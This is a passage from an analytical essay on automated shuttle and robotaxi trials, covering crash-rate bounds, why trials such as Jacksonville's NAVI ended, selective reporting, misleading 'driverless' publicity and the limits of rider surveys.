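Evidence from other places can be combined with a trial's own. Suppose the same model of vehicle has driven M miles elsewhere without an incident, and give each of those miles a weight w between 0 and 1, according to how closely the conditions match. The bound becomes

highest rate not excluded ≈ 3/(n + wM)

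If vans like Jacksonville's had driven another 500,000 clean miles elsewhere, giving those miles full weight (w = 1) would lower the bound from one per 20,000 miles to one per 187,000. With w = 0.1, the bound would be one per 37,000. The result depends almost entirely on the choice of w.

Pooling is promising because there were many trials. If the 347 automated vehicles that entered the United States under NHTSA's exemptions had each run at 5 mph for as many hours a year as the Las Vegas shuttle, they would have covered 1.6 million miles in about seven months. But they were different models on different routes, and some had collisions. At Yellowstone, the rate of disengagements changed sixfold when the same two shuttles moved to another route. That is a reason to keep w low for collisions too, until someone shows that collision rates vary less.

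The strongest evidence from outside the trials concerns severity. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a shuttle at 12 mph carries 16% of the energy it would have at 30 mph. It can stop in a few metres, and a person it hits is much less likely to die. We know this from physics without needing trial miles, so the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation are less relevant to a slow shuttle than to a car on a motorway. But low speed doesn't limit how fast a car or truck may hit the shuttle, and in Columbus a stop from 7.1 mph was enough to put a seated passenger on the floor.

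Earlier miles also become weaker evidence when the vehicle or its operation changes. EasyMile's shuttles returned to service with new software, seat belts and no standing passengers, so the miles they had driven before the suspension came from a somewhat different service. Removing the attendant is a much bigger change, and an operator who does so has little basis for giving full weight to miles driven with an attendant aboard.

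## How the trials ended, and why

Most trials stopped within a year, though longer ones would have produced stronger evidence. Searcy and Good found that American agencies had tested shuttles only in time-limited programmes, none of which became a sustained transit service. Sponsors gave varied reasons for ending the trials, and not all of them concerned the technology.

### When the supplier failed

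Toronto hired Local Motors in 2020 to run a free Olli shuttle between the West Rouge neighbourhood and a commuter railway station, but the shuttle never carried the public. According to the City of Toronto (2022), the partners abandoned the road trial in January 2022, a month before its planned end, for two main reasons. Local Motors had closed, so nobody could provide technical support. Ontario's transport ministry had also suspended its approval after the Whitby crash, which involved a different Olli.

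The delay before these two events may be evidence of how well the Toronto shuttle drove, though the events themselves are not. Public service was due to start in 2021, but the partners postponed it while they kept evaluating the shuttle's performance. They tested it for two months that autumn on local and main roads, in rain and snow. If the shuttle had satisfied them on schedule, it could have carried passengers for some time before its maker closed.

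The project had two goals, according to Mass Transit's *Toronto's West Rouge AV shuttle trial wraps on-road tests* (2022). Residents were to use the shuttle and give feedback, and the partners were to learn about the technology. The trial failed completely on the first goal, but the city could still claim to have met the second.

Local Motors had earlier informally promised North Carolina two shuttles, which officials then included in their bids for federal grants. By late 2019 the company had not built them, so the state turned to EasyMile, which already had federal permission to run on public roads.

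Navya's difficulties did not stop every trial that used its vehicles. The company went into receivership, and the French vehicle maker Gaussin and the Japanese electronics company Macnica bought it in April 2023. Gaussin sold its stake in 2024, and the business now operates as Navya Mobility, mostly owned by Macnica. North Carolina's trial in Cary ran a Navya shuttle from March to June 2023, including during the sale. A separate company, Beep, supplied the staff and ran the service, which may have helped the trial continue.

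### When the vehicle or the road was the problem

The Treasure Island trial is the clearest example of one that ended for a technical reason, because the shuttle's stored map did not match a new road layout. The reason is less clear for North Carolina's first trial, in Raleigh, which opened on 7 February 2020 and closed on 25 February. It very probably ended because NHTSA suspended passenger service on EasyMile shuttles that day, after the fall in Columbus.

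The Raleigh shuttle had not caused the suspension, but it had run for only about half its scheduled hours, so the state had little reason to press for more time.

The state's later trials ran for set periods, so their end dates are not evidence about reliability. Officials' next decisions are more informative. Searcy and Good concluded that the technology was not ready to scale up, citing frequent interruptions from technical faults, weak batteries and bad weather. They expected the programme's future work to include automation in full-size buses and vans.

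### When passengers or funding ran out

Scotland's CAVForth project shows how hard it can be to tell a planned ending from a failure. From May 2023, the bus company Stagecoach ran five automated full-size buses on a 14-mile route across the Forth Road Bridge to the edge of Edinburgh. The software drove part of each trip, at up to 50 mph, and a driver did the rest. Stagecoach's *Ferrytoll to Edinburgh Park with AB1* gives 14 February 2025 as the last day.

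Stagecoach said that it closed the service because passenger numbers were too low to continue, according to The Courier's *Stagecoach ends world first driverless Fife bus service*. But its innovation manager also said that the company had always planned to stop in early 2025, when the project's funding ended, as The Courier's *Fife driverless bus service ends* reports. Both can be true, since someone has to decide whether to keep paying when a grant ends, and low passenger numbers make it easier to stop. The BBC's *'World first' driverless bus service to be dropped* puts the project's estimated cost at £6.1 million, more than two-thirds of it from the UK government.

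The low ridership had a cause unrelated to automation. Planners chose the route before the pandemic to serve a busy business park, and commuting then changed. Automation also had not made the service cheaper to staff, because the buses still needed up to two drivers. During one system upgrade, a driver operated the bus for the whole route.

*Blow for autonomous bus plans as Stagecoach pulls out of trials* (Stonham, 2025) reports that Stagecoach withdrew from all its automated vehicle projects in March 2025 to concentrate on ordinary buses. Stagecoach would have had a reason to stay if it had expected to save on wages soon, but it might also have left a promising technology because it could not afford to wait.

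### Jacksonville's permanent service

The Jacksonville Transportation Authority presented its automated vans as a permanent service. The Neighborhood Autonomous Vehicle Innovation system (NAVI) opened on 30 June 2025 as the first phase of a network meant to replace the Skyway, the city's elevated monorail. Its electric Ford vans ran a 3.5-mile downtown route with 12 stops on weekdays from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m.

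The project cost $65 million, according to News4JAX's *The City spent $5.5M on driverless public shuttles*. Local funds covered $39.5 million, the state paid $13 million and a federal grant covered the rest. The authority bought 14 vans at about $390,000 each. Beep operated them under a $36 million contract, and Oxa supplied the software, according to the authority's *U2C NAVI Case Study*.

Before the launch, the authority's chief executive, Nat Ford, expected to remove the attendants from the vans within six months to a year, depending on how the vans performed and how often attendants had to intervene, Jacksonville Today reported. On launch day Beep's chief executive, Joe Moye, said there would be an attendant "likely for the first year" because riders needed time to get used to the technology. Van performance and rider familiarity are separate criteria, and a service could meet one without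 meeting the other.

Wilson (2026) reports in *Is America's 'First Autonomous Transit System' Really Dead?* that every van still had an attendant behind the wheel in October 2026. Wilson notes that federal rules also limit which vehicles may run without a driver, so intervention counts would better show how much the vans needed their attendants. Sustainable Bus' *Jacksonville's autonomous bus project NAVI completes first year* (2026) reports the authority's first-year results, including 15,200 passengers, over 80 detours and the 61,000 automated miles. The reported results omit the number of interventions and the total mileage needed to calculate the software's share of the driving.

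The year's total works out to about 60 passengers per weekday. State and regional planners had projected 280 a day by 2035. The vans' 61,000 miles amount to more than 17,000 loops of 3.5 miles each, so they picked up fewer than one passenger per loop on average.

Ridership fell by about 15% from the first half-year to the second, according to Action News Jax's *'Ready to pull the plug'* (2026). Fares do not explain the fall, because rides were free throughout the second half-year but for only a little over half of the first. Monthly ridership dropped from 1,797 in September 2025 to 819 in November after the authority introduced a $1.75 fare, according to News4JAX's *JTA fare cuts came amid budget shortfall, lower NAVI ridership* (2026). The authority abolished the fare in mid-December.

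The early passenger figures are also inconsistent. Jacksonville Today's *Driverless Downtown shuttles are drawing few riders* (2025) gives a total of 6,853 for the first three months. Action News Jax gives August as the busiest month, with 1,924 riders, which would limit the total for July, August and September to 5,645. The single day of service in June is unlikely to account for the remaining 1,200 or so riders.

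Some of the ridership counts may have included staff. In November 2025, Action News Jax's *JTA employees paid to ride NAVI shuttle, inflating ridership on taxpayers' dime* reported that employees had ridden the vans during working hours. An internal email in August had urged staff to sign up because "we are in dire need of riders", according to Jacksonville Daily Record's *Duval DOGE probes disappointing ridership numbers for autonomous shuttle system*.

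The authority denied inflating its figures and said that the employees were ambassadors who helped riders become familiar with the service. The same rides could have helped newcomers and still inflated the figures, because staff rides are not evidence of demand. The month of the email was also the busiest month, so part of the later decline may be due to staff riding less. The authority could settle this by publishing ridership without staff. Florida's attorney general has since subpoenaed its financial records, including statements on NAVI ridership that could affect state funding.

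In November 2025 the authority learned that Oxa was leaving passenger transport and would end its service that December. Nat Ford told city councillors that switching to another supplier could take up to six months, during which attendants would have to drive the vans manually. The main contractor, Balfour Beatty, replied that a solution was in place and service would continue uninterrupted, according to Action News Jax's *Software issue could put the brakes on self-driving function of NAVI shuttles*. The authority had also reserved 100 purpose-built shuttles from a new supplier, Holon, for its next vehicles, but by July 2026 Holon had given no new date for its delayed Jacksonville factory, Action News Jax reported.

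The authority's finances were also deteriorating. It overspent by $19 million in the year to September 2025, and the city's auditor attributed $7 million of the overruns to NAVI's operating costs. A year later it faced a $39 million shortfall, cut nearly 200 jobs and decided to close the Skyway. It also announced that NAVI would stop running on 1 January 2027 (Action News Jax, *City leaders point finger at NAVI, ex-CEO, administrations past and present*, 2026).

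The interim chief executive, Cleveland Ferguson, said the vans would revert to manual driving because the software was due to expire. The change would save about $487,000 a month, according to a News4JAX report quoted in thelakelander's forum thread *Let's Get Back to the Basics at JTA* (2026). At that rate, the service cost at least $380 per passenger in its first year, not counting the $65 million. The Jaxson's *The NAVI Experiment*, by long-standing critics of the project, puts the annual running cost at $7.3 million, or about $480 per passenger.

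On 19 November 2026 the authority's board approved a financial recovery plan that shelves long-term capital projects. According to a Jacksonville Business Journal article quoted in thelakelander's thread, the plan leaves the future of the Skyway and NAVI unresolved. The authority will seek relief from its federal and state funders while trying to avoid demands to repay grants. NAVI is due to stop running at the end of December.

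### Would a better vehicle have lasted?

One way to separate technical limits from other causes is to ask whether each service would have survived with a vehicle that never needed human help.

| Service | Why it ended | With a fully reliable driverless vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto | Maker closed, approval suspended | Might have carried passengers in 2021, but would still have lost its supplier |
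| Raleigh, 2020 | Probably the federal suspension | Would probably have lasted until its planned end |
| Treasure Island | Stored map no longer matched the road | Would have lasted until its planned end |
| Cary and Charlotte, 2023 | End of a set period | Same end date, but a stronger case for an extension |
| CAVForth | Low ridership, end of funding | Lower wage costs, same shortage of passengers |
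| Jacksonville | Budget shortfall, expiring software | Lower wage costs, same shortage of passengers |

The last two rows are the hardest to judge because cost and demand depend partly on the technology. A vehicle that needs an attendant costs more to run, and a slow one attracts fewer riders. As a rough calculation for Jacksonville, ten vans in service for 12 hours on about 255 weekdays a year need about 30,600 attendant hours. At an assumed $40 an hour, that comes to about $1.2 million, or 17% of The Jaxson's figure for running costs. Without attendants, each passenger would still have cost about $400.

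More passengers would have helped, but the Skyway had more and still closed. It had run without drivers on its own track since 1989 and carried about 1,000 people per weekday in 2026. Its last day was 30 October 2026, two months before NAVI is due to stop. Nobody doubted that the Skyway could run without a driver, but it was old and needed expensive work, and an agency short of money can close a driverless system even if it works.

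In general, a trial's end is evidence that its shuttle was unreliable only to the extent that a trial with a reliable shuttle would have been more likely to continue. Suppose that 95% of trials with reliable shuttles end within two years because their funding runs out, and that 99% of trials with unreliable shuttles end in the same period. A trial ending within two years then raises the odds that its shuttle was unreliable by a factor of only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. A trial continuing past two years is much stronger evidence, because it raises the odds that the shuttle was reliable by a factor of five (5% against 1%).

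Under the same invented figures, the general lack of lasting services is stronger evidence of unreliability than any single closure. If every shuttle had been reliable, each trial would have had about a 5% chance of continuing, and the chance of a hundred independent trials all ending would have been less than 1% (0.95 to the power of 100 is about 0.006).

But the trials were not independent, because many used the same few shuttle models and were affected by the same pandemic. American trials also ran under exemptions for research and demonstrations, which made it hard for even a reliable shuttle to become a regular service. If any shuttle's chance of continuing was close to zero, the lack of lasting services is weak evidence about the vehicles. It therefore counts against the shuttles, but less than the faults, interventions and lost hours that some trials recorded directly.

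### Trials that left no report

Three of North Carolina's four trials have a final report. Raleigh, the one without a report, had the lowest uptime. Average uptime was 81% across the three trials with reports and 74% across all four.

Pooling hours across the trials makes Raleigh's poor result less visible, because a trial that stops early contributes few hours. Including Raleigh lowers the share of scheduled hours that were run only from 82% to 79%. Readers can check this because Searcy and Good included Raleigh's hours in their review of the whole programme, nearly five years after the trial. The lack of a separate report may be innocent, since the trial lasted less than three weeks and the pandemic followed almost immediately.

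A trial that goes badly is less likely to produce a report. The staff who kept the records may lose their jobs when the maker closes, and a sponsor has little reason to pay for an evaluation of a service that nobody will continue. A trial that never opens to the public has no scheduled service from which to calculate uptime, so averages leave it out instead of counting it as zero. When Toronto announced the end of its trial, it said the partners had gathered data on the technology's limitations but gave no performance figures.

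Selective publication can raise the average uptime in published reports even when every report is accurate. Suppose, in an invented example, that 60 of 100 trials achieve 90% uptime and the other 40 achieve 40%, for a true average of 70%. If sponsors publish reports on 80% of the good trials and 20% of the poor ones, the resulting 48 good reports and 8 poor ones show an average of 83%.

Press coverage may be biased in the opposite direction, because a cancelled service is more newsworthy than an uneventful one. But news stories seldom include the figures needed to correct the average. Coverage of Jacksonville has focused on budgets and ridership rather than how often attendants had to take over. In the invented example, a town that relied on the published reports would expect 83% uptime and about a one-in-seven chance of a poor result, when the actual chance would be two in five.

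## How a trial became a public claim of readiness

Few people read evaluation reports. Most learned about the shuttles from a launch announcement, a headline or a free ride, and these tended to leave out conditions the operators knew well. This is easiest to see in Jacksonville, where the transit authority, its contractor and several news outlets described the same vans within a few days of each other.

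### "Driverless" with an attendant in the driver's seat

The vans opened to the public on 30 June 2025. Three days earlier, the Jacksonville Transportation Authority issued a press release, *JTA Launches Nation's First Public Transportation Autonomous Vehicle Revenue Service* (2025), in which its chief executive, Nat Ford, said that the city was "fully deploying" the country's first autonomous public transport vehicle in revenue service. The release lists the hours, stops and number of seats but doesn't mention that an attendant would ride in every van. *Beep Launches NAVI*, the operator's announcement reposted on the website of its investor Intel Capital, describes the service as the nation's first "fully autonomous" transit system.

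Some news outlets went further and wrote "driverless". Jacksonville Free Press' *JTA Launches Nations First Public Driverless Vehicle Revenue Service* reprinted the authority's text but used "driverless" in the headline. Cities Today's *Jacksonville launches first driverless public transport service in US* also used the word in its headline. News4JAX's *Jacksonville's first driverless public transportation service begins Monday* (2025) did too, but mentioned that the attendant would be there "just in case". On launch day, Beep's Joe Moye told News4JAX that the vans were in "full autonomous mode" and, in his next sentence, that they had an attendant on board.

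Moye's two statements are compatible because "driverless" and "autonomous" can mean either that software is doing the driving or that nobody is there to take over. A buyer can infer staffing needs only from the second meaning. The phrase "just in case" also suggests a rare emergency, but Jacksonville Today (2025) reported in October that attendants monitored the van's progress, answered questions and took over when necessary.

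The authority's *U2C NAVI Case Study* lists an onboard attendant under the heading "Hybrid Safety Model". Another passage describes attendants and "ambassadors" who answered questions during the first three months, which makes the attendants sound like a temporary courtesy, but every van still had one behind the wheel in October 2026.

*Jacksonville* (2025), an article in the American transit industry magazine *Passenger Transport*, called the service the first use of "driverless cars" on a fixed route. The preceding paragraph was about the robotaxis of San Francisco and Las Vegas, which carry passengers with no attendant. The Jacksonville vehicles had an attendant in the front seat, which passengers could see but readers elsewhere could not. Those readers included transit managers in other cities, who were the people most likely to act on the comparison.

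Europe had similar headlines. When Scotland's CAVForth service closed, both the BBC and The Courier called it "driverless", although a person drove part of every trip and the buses sometimes needed two drivers.

Coverage of the 2020 launch in Raleigh, North Carolina, used the same words. Searcy and Good list a university news story about a "Driverless Shuttle" and a University of North Carolina School of Government blog post that introduced the state's "First Fully Autonomous Vehicle". Five years later they reported that the shuttles "are not designed to be fully autonomous". They also explained why people might have thought otherwise. The designers had assumed high to full automation, so the vehicles often had no driver's cockpit and looked driverless even when someone was standing inside with a controller.

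Some claims concerned safety instead of staffing. The Jacksonville case study says that the vans can brake three times faster than a human and that human error, distraction or impairment causes 93% of deaths on American roads. Neither figure shows how safe the vans are. Fast braking does not help if the software brakes for the wrong thing, as passengers found in Columbus. The share of deaths that humans cause does not show how many mistakes the software would make in their place. On launch day, News4JAX reported that the vans could recognise new obstacles and adjust their routes. When one van braked abruptly for new construction cones during the ride, the story presented this as a sign that the system was still learning.

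### Commitments that came before the evidence

By launch day, according to News4JAX, the authority had approved buying 14 Holon shuttles, a different model that would not be available until 2027 at the earliest. In its release, the authority also promised two more phases over the next ten years, which would turn the elevated Skyway into a roadway for automated vehicles serving four more districts. According to Sustainable Bus, the plan grew to as many as 100 Holon shuttles in late 2025. The first purchase could not have been based on the vans' record in passenger service, because they had none yet.

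The authority had lined up most of the $65 million before any headline appeared, so the launch publicity did not cause the original spending. The publicity may have helped to defend that money and win support for the next phase, but this is hard to show. Jimmy Peluso, the council member for the area, told Jacksonville Today that the service should have begun "where it could actually get some real use".

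The claims grew as the service aged. On its first anniversary, the Jacksonville Transportation Authority said that the vans had moved the technology beyond "limited demonstrations and pilot projects" and that the 989 riders in May 2026 reflected growing public adoption and confidence. Ridership that month was higher than in the worst month of the previous autumn but only about half that of August 2025. The authority decided before the end of the year to stop running the vans.

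The case study is inconsistent about when revenue service began. The chief executive's message gives the date as 30 June 2025, but a list in the same document says that the vans were the first in revenue service "after its introductory free period", which ended on 30 September. The earlier date is defensible, because transit agencies commonly use "revenue service" for any time a vehicle is open to passengers. But a reader who took "revenue" to mean that passengers were paying would have been right for only about two and a half months, since the authority dropped the fare in December.

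Competition for grants is a more likely link between claims and budgets than headlines are. In 2015, the federal government launched the Smart Cities Challenge, a contest for transport funding. According to the National Academies, 75% of the applications included automated vehicles. No low-speed shuttle was yet running a regular public service in the United States, so cities were promising automated vehicles based on what developers expected the vehicles to do.

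Stilgoe and Mladenović (2022), in *The politics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that such expectations are never just predictions, because they attract money and attention in the present. They add that developers like to talk about what their vehicles can do and are less likely to mention the conditions those vehicles depend on, such as road type and mobile coverage. Their article is a commentary and measures neither tendency, but the Jacksonville announcements fit the second well.

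In an interview with Smart Cities Dive, the transport writer David Zipper said he thinks many pilots happen because a city leader fears missing out and wants the technology on the street before other cities have it.

### When a smooth ride is evidence

A launch ride looks like a test. The sociologist of science Trevor Pinch argued in 1993 that a test supports a prediction only if the test and the later use are alike in the ways that matter. No test is identical to use, so someone always has to judge whether the two are similar enough. For a shuttle, the similarities that matter include the weather, the parked cars and whether a person is there to help.

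Harry Collins had drawn a related distinction in 1988 between experiments and public displays. The result of an experiment is in doubt until the experiment is run, while the organisers of a display arrange the result in advance. A display can be honest, as when a chemistry teacher repeats a reaction that always works, but it becomes misleading when the audience takes it for an experiment.

Suppose one shuttle can finish 99% of its loops unaided and another only 80%. A visitor who rides ten loops would see no rescue about 90% of the time with the better shuttle and 11% of the time with the worse one, so ten loops without a rescue give the visitor good reason to think the shuttle is the better one. But if staff clear the route so well that both shuttles finish 99% of loops, the same ten rides are equally likely with either, and the visitor could not tell which shuttle it was even after a hundred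 more.

The way trials defined success also blurred the difference between demonstrated capability and deployed reliability. The State of Utah's final report on its EZ10 trial says that the project met all six of its goals, one of which was to find out what the public thought of automated vehicles. The same report says the shuttle was available for about 89% of scheduled time overall and 76% at the University of Utah. It notes that transit should generally be available at least 95% of the time, and that the shuttle fell short even though it ran in a much simpler environment and got more attention than most buses. Someone who heard only that the trial met every goal could easily conclude that the shuttle was nearly ready.

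Searcy and Good advise sponsors to choose measures of success that allow for the technology's limits compared with conventional transit. This is reasonable for research on an unfinished product. It also means that a successful trial is not the same as a successful bus service, and a sponsor who reports "success" could mean either.

### Who answered the surveys

Sponsors often cited riders' approval as a main result. Utah's survey is among the more detailed. At each site, staff called ambassadors met people with a tablet as they stepped off the shuttle. Of the 789 people who answered, 708 had ridden. Another 33 answered a separate online survey. The table shows the share who agreed with each statement.

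| | Riders, on site (708) | Non-riders, on site (81) | Online (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicles can make travel safer | 94% | 62% | 76% |
| Automated shuttles could complement public transport | 97% | 79% | 88% |
| Looking forward to automated vehicles on the roads | 92% | 68% | 76% |

The State of Utah took the gap in opinion between riders and non-riders partly as support for the view that riding improves people's opinion. It also warned that people who come to a shuttle stop and agree to answer questions probably like the technology already. This self-selection could produce the whole gap. Suppose that 1,000 people pass the stop, 700 of them in favour of automated vehicles and 300 not, and that riding changes nobody's mind. If half of those in favour ride and a tenth of the others do, 350 of the 380 riders (92%) are in favour, compared with 350 of the 620 non-riders (56%).

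Utah also found that 95% of riders said they had a more positive attitude after their ride. The survey had no earlier answers for comparison, and its question mentioned only a positive change. Some riders probably did become more comfortable, since ambassadors met people who were hesitant at first and relaxed once on board. But the survey likely exaggerated the effect, because project staff put the question to people who had just had a free ride.

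Approval does not seem to track reliability. Searcy and Good report that most riders had a good experience in all three North Carolina trials that published results, although the average time between disengagements ranged from 27 to 141 minutes. Their review of other trials also found that riders at the University of Michigan were generally satisfied and trusted the shuttle, and that public opinion on Treasure Island was generally positive. The surveys asked different questions, so the comparison is loose. Still, a town cannot use approval to choose a shuttle when nearly every trial gets favourable results.

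Rider surveys reach only people who got a ride, so they miss anyone who waited for a suspended shuttle and then walked. In the North Carolina survey, riders agreed least that the shuttle had arrived within a reasonable time, even though it had arrived for all of them.

Most Utah riders were not relying on the shuttle. Only 13% were changing to or from a bus or train, and most of the others had come for the novelty. A stop that would make a commuter miss a train would delay a sightseer by only a few minutes. The project team noticed more repeat passengers at sites where the shuttle stayed longer, so a longer trial might have drawn riders who judged it more strictly.

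### Trust with a person in reserve

Nearly all the Utah riders (98%) said they had felt safe. Fewer (82%) said they would feel safe without an attendant, though they had not ridden without one. The State of Utah called the 82% a positive finding that justified looking further into service without an operator.

The attendant probably produced some of the trust. In 2019 psychologists at the University of Utah filmed the shuttle's attendants at work and categorized what they did. On an average day the attendants spent 26% of their time explaining the shuttle to riders, 13% in casual conversation and only 3% driving manually. They also waved to people outside the shuttle about 29 times a day. Riders who say they trusted the shuttle may therefore mean that they trusted the attendant.

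A year later the same laboratory tried to separate the two. The researchers paid 96 people $30 each to ride an EZ10 around the campus. Half rode with a uniformed attendant whose controller hung from his neck. The other half rode with an attendant disguised as a student photographer, who wore headphones and hid the controller in his camera bag. He boarded after each participant, as if out of curiosity. Afterwards the researchers asked participants how obvious it was that the other passenger was the operator. On a scale from 1 to 10, answers averaged 1.59 for the disguised attendant and 9.69 for the one in uniform.

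Participants who rode with a disguised attendant rated their comfort at 9.52 out of 10, compared with 9.65 for those who rode with a uniformed one. The two groups rated the safety monitoring at 9.48 and 9.69, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the group with the uniformed attendant felt more welcome (9.83 against 9.31) and better informed (9.10 against 8.35).

This is much better evidence about trust in driverless shuttles than a hypothetical survey question, because the participants really believed that nobody was in charge, but it is not evidence about driverless operation. An attendant would normally have had to take over several times on the route, which would have revealed the disguise, so members of the research team hid along the road, removed obstacles and directed traffic elsewhere. Even so, the video shows an average of 1.86 manual interventions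 per ride, compared with 3.47 when the attendant was in uniform.

The design has other weaknesses. The researchers say they assigned participants randomly, but they ran all the disguised rides in the first week and all the visible ones in the second, so any other change between the weeks could have affected the comparison. The pandemic had almost emptied the campus. Ratings this close to 10 also leave little room for a difference to show.

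Passenger ratings are limited evidence of what a shuttle can do. Participants who were asked how well the shuttle avoided and manoeuvred around obstacles gave it an average of 9.31 out of 10 with the disguised attendant and 9.23 with the visible one, although the EZ10 could not steer round an obstacle without human help. They may have been rating its stopping, which was good. Because researchers had cleared the route, participants could not find out what the shuttle would do behind a parked van.

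The researchers listed most of these limits themselves. The State of Utah's summary cites the study as evidence that automation is "very effective" at meeting riders' expectations, but doesn't mention the people hiding along the route. The summary also says that trust depends on what riders expect, whether or not the vehicle operates safely, which is a good reason not to use trust as a sign of safety.

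### The failure that riders noticed

People could still be critical of the shuttle despite the publicity and free rides. In the 2019 study, riders whose trip included an emergency stop rated the experience lower, were less likely to say that the shuttle had met their expectations, and were more likely to think that it had needed the attendant's help. The correlations were small, between about −0.15 and −0.19, but they plausibly reflect an effect of the emergency stops, because riders did not choose which trips would have one.

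Riders could feel a hard stop but not most other failures. A shuttle that briefly drifts out of position, or fails to detect a cone beside its path, rides as smoothly as one that is working properly. Riders therefore marked the shuttles down for excessive caution but hardly at all for missing a hazard. A company that tuned its software to please passengers would reduce sudden stops, as EasyMile did for safety reasons after Columbus, and could not tell from the surveys if it had gone too far.

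Speed was the other common complaint. In the 2020 interviews, both groups made significantly more negative than positive comments about it. Some people who declined a ride at a Utah conference centre told staff that they were interested in the technology but that this route was only for show.

### The case for inviting the public

Sponsors had good reasons for letting the public ride. Polls had found that many people distrusted automated vehicles, but most of those asked had never ridden in or seen one. A transit agency needs to know whether people would use a service before planning it, and residents have a right to a say in what runs on their streets. Searcy and Good name public involvement in these decisions as a condition of success, and North Carolina's goals included teaching people about the technology's capabilities and limitations.

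Public involvement also turned up faults that engineers had missed. Utah invited blind and visually impaired people to try the shuttle. The project found that an exterior Braille button read "door" instead of "ramp", that the electric shuttle was too quiet for people who listen for an approaching bus, and that the wheelchair ramp was too steep at some stops. North Carolina held sessions with disabled residents, their caregivers and the staff of special transport services. These findings are valid however often the software needed help, because a perfectly reliable shuttle would have had the same faults.

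Urbanism Next's *Community Engagement in Autonomous Vehicle Pilot Projects* draws on pilots in Detroit, Pittsburgh, San José and Miami-Dade County and recommends early and inclusive engagement. It also finds that cities often lack the in-house expertise to manage such projects. Such a city relies heavily on the company's account of what the vehicle can do, and may repeat it to residents in good faith.

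Engagement is harder to defend when its purpose is to persuade. Stilgoe and Mladenović recall a senior European Union official who told an expert group not to discuss whether automation was desirable or feasible, and said the main objective was to increase public trust and acceptance. This is a single remark, reported by two critics of the industry. But if acceptance is the aim, a trial that leaves people with doubts has failed, even when the doubts are justified. LPE Project's *Innovation for Who* argues instead that cities should neither test products for technology companies nor run pilots merely to show that they are keeping up.

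### What planners learned

McAslan, Najar Arevalo and colleagues (2021), in *Pilot project purgatory*, interviewed planners and analysed documents to assess automated vehicle pilots across American cities. They found that the pilots' goals had little connection with the cities' own transport goals and that sponsors put too much weight on benefits unrelated to transport. Cities seldom used one pilot to improve the next or to develop policy. The researchers concluded that the pilots were of limited value for transport planning and might even narrow planners' ideas about what else was possible.

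The study covers automated vehicles in general, not only shuttles, and predates several of the better-documented trials. Its evidence is what planners said and wrote, which is suitable for finding out what they had learned but not for measuring how much their beliefs had changed.

European research has produced similar findings. *Driving change*, by Fraske, Weiser and colleagues, reviewed the literature on such experiments and found that most of them focused on the vehicles and their technology. According to the review, policymakers often use terms such as "living lab" without doing the design work with residents that the terms imply.

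In *On different lanes*, Stein, Fraske and Schippl offer an explanation for why weak results change so little. They compared Hamburg, which ties its trials to set public transport goals, with Karlsruhe, which runs them as open-ended research. They distinguish expectations, provisional assumptions about what will work, from visions, lasting shared ideas of the future a city wants. Trial results mainly change expectations and affect visions only slowly and indirectly, so a city can learn that one shuttle performed badly and remain just as committed to automated transport.

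North Carolina's transport department kept its commitments small from the start. It leased its first shuttle because the vehicle was for research, not for the state's fleet. In 2022 it cancelled a planned trial in Cary, along with its contract with EasyMile, after technical problems and long delays. It concluded in its final report that the technology was "not ready to be mainstreamed or scaled". The state then turned from purpose-built shuttles to conventional buses and vans equipped with automated driving systems, which it expected to fit better into existing services.

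This is clear evidence that trials do not always end in overstatement. The state changed course even though riders had liked the shuttles, but it kept its vision. The same report describes automated vehicles as promising and predicts that the next generation of purpose-built shuttles will be faster and more capable, though it notes that nobody fully knows yet what they can do.

Few studies have tested directly whether trials change what officials believe. A simple study could ask officials, before and after a trial, what share of trips they expect a shuttle to finish without help, and compare their answers with the trial log. Another could describe the same service to two groups of transit managers, as "driverless" to one and as automated with an attendant in the driver's seat to the other, and ask both how soon they would consider buying it. Until someone runs such studies, the evidence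 that publicity made officials overconfident comes from the wording of announcements, the timing of purchases and interviews with planners. North Carolina's record suggests that officials who see the operating figures can resist the publicity, but it is only one state, and its officials received regular reports from the operators.

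## How far the lesson extends: robotaxis and software agents

By the time North Carolina gave up on small shuttles, other automated vehicles had carried passengers for years with nobody in the driver's seat. Comparing the shuttles with those vehicles can show how many of the shuttles' problems came from automated driving itself.

### Robotaxis on city streets

Driverless vehicles have long run on dedicated tracks, such as those of the Dutch ParkShuttle and Jacksonville's Skyway, but Waymo's robotaxis share ordinary streets with other road users. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, most of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles.

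The company compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The approximate counts in this table are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

| Crash outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
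| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The method avoids several weaknesses of the shuttle claims. It counts crashes regardless of fault, whereas Jacksonville's announcement covered only incidents the software caused. It also counts crashed vehicles on both sides of the comparison, which removes one problem with measuring shuttles against the national crash rate.

The human crash rates come from police records in the counties where Waymo operates, and the company weights them by how much its cars drive in each part of a city. This is the reweighting described earlier for shuttle routes, except that it adjusts the human rate instead of the machine's. Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because federal researchers estimate that 32% of them are not reported to police. It does not correct the human rates for the other two outcomes, and this omission, if anything, favours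 the human drivers.

The most striking figure is based on the fewest crashes, only three. If crashes occur at random, that count is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance, or a reduction of 85% to 99%. Waymo also leaves a case out of the serious category if it cannot obtain the police report. If three cases were missing for this reason, the count would double, but the reduction would still be 90%.

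Waymo's comparison group of human drivers includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, and the company knows of no public data that would let it compare its cars with taxi drivers instead. The cities where it operates get hardly any snow. Critics cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance and that catastrophic crashes are rare. That rarity matters most for deaths, which Waymo's table combines with serious injuries. By the 3/n bound, even 271.3 million miles without a death would fall just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. The record is therefore strong evidence about injuries but much weaker evidence about deaths.

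Waymo did this analysis itself, but outside researchers can rebuild it from federally required crash reports, and the methods have appeared in peer-reviewed papers.

None of these figures shows how often a car stopped and needed a person to get it moving, which is part of deployed reliability. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces broader data reporting and new standards for remote staff, which may eventually help supply that data.

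### California's freeway restriction

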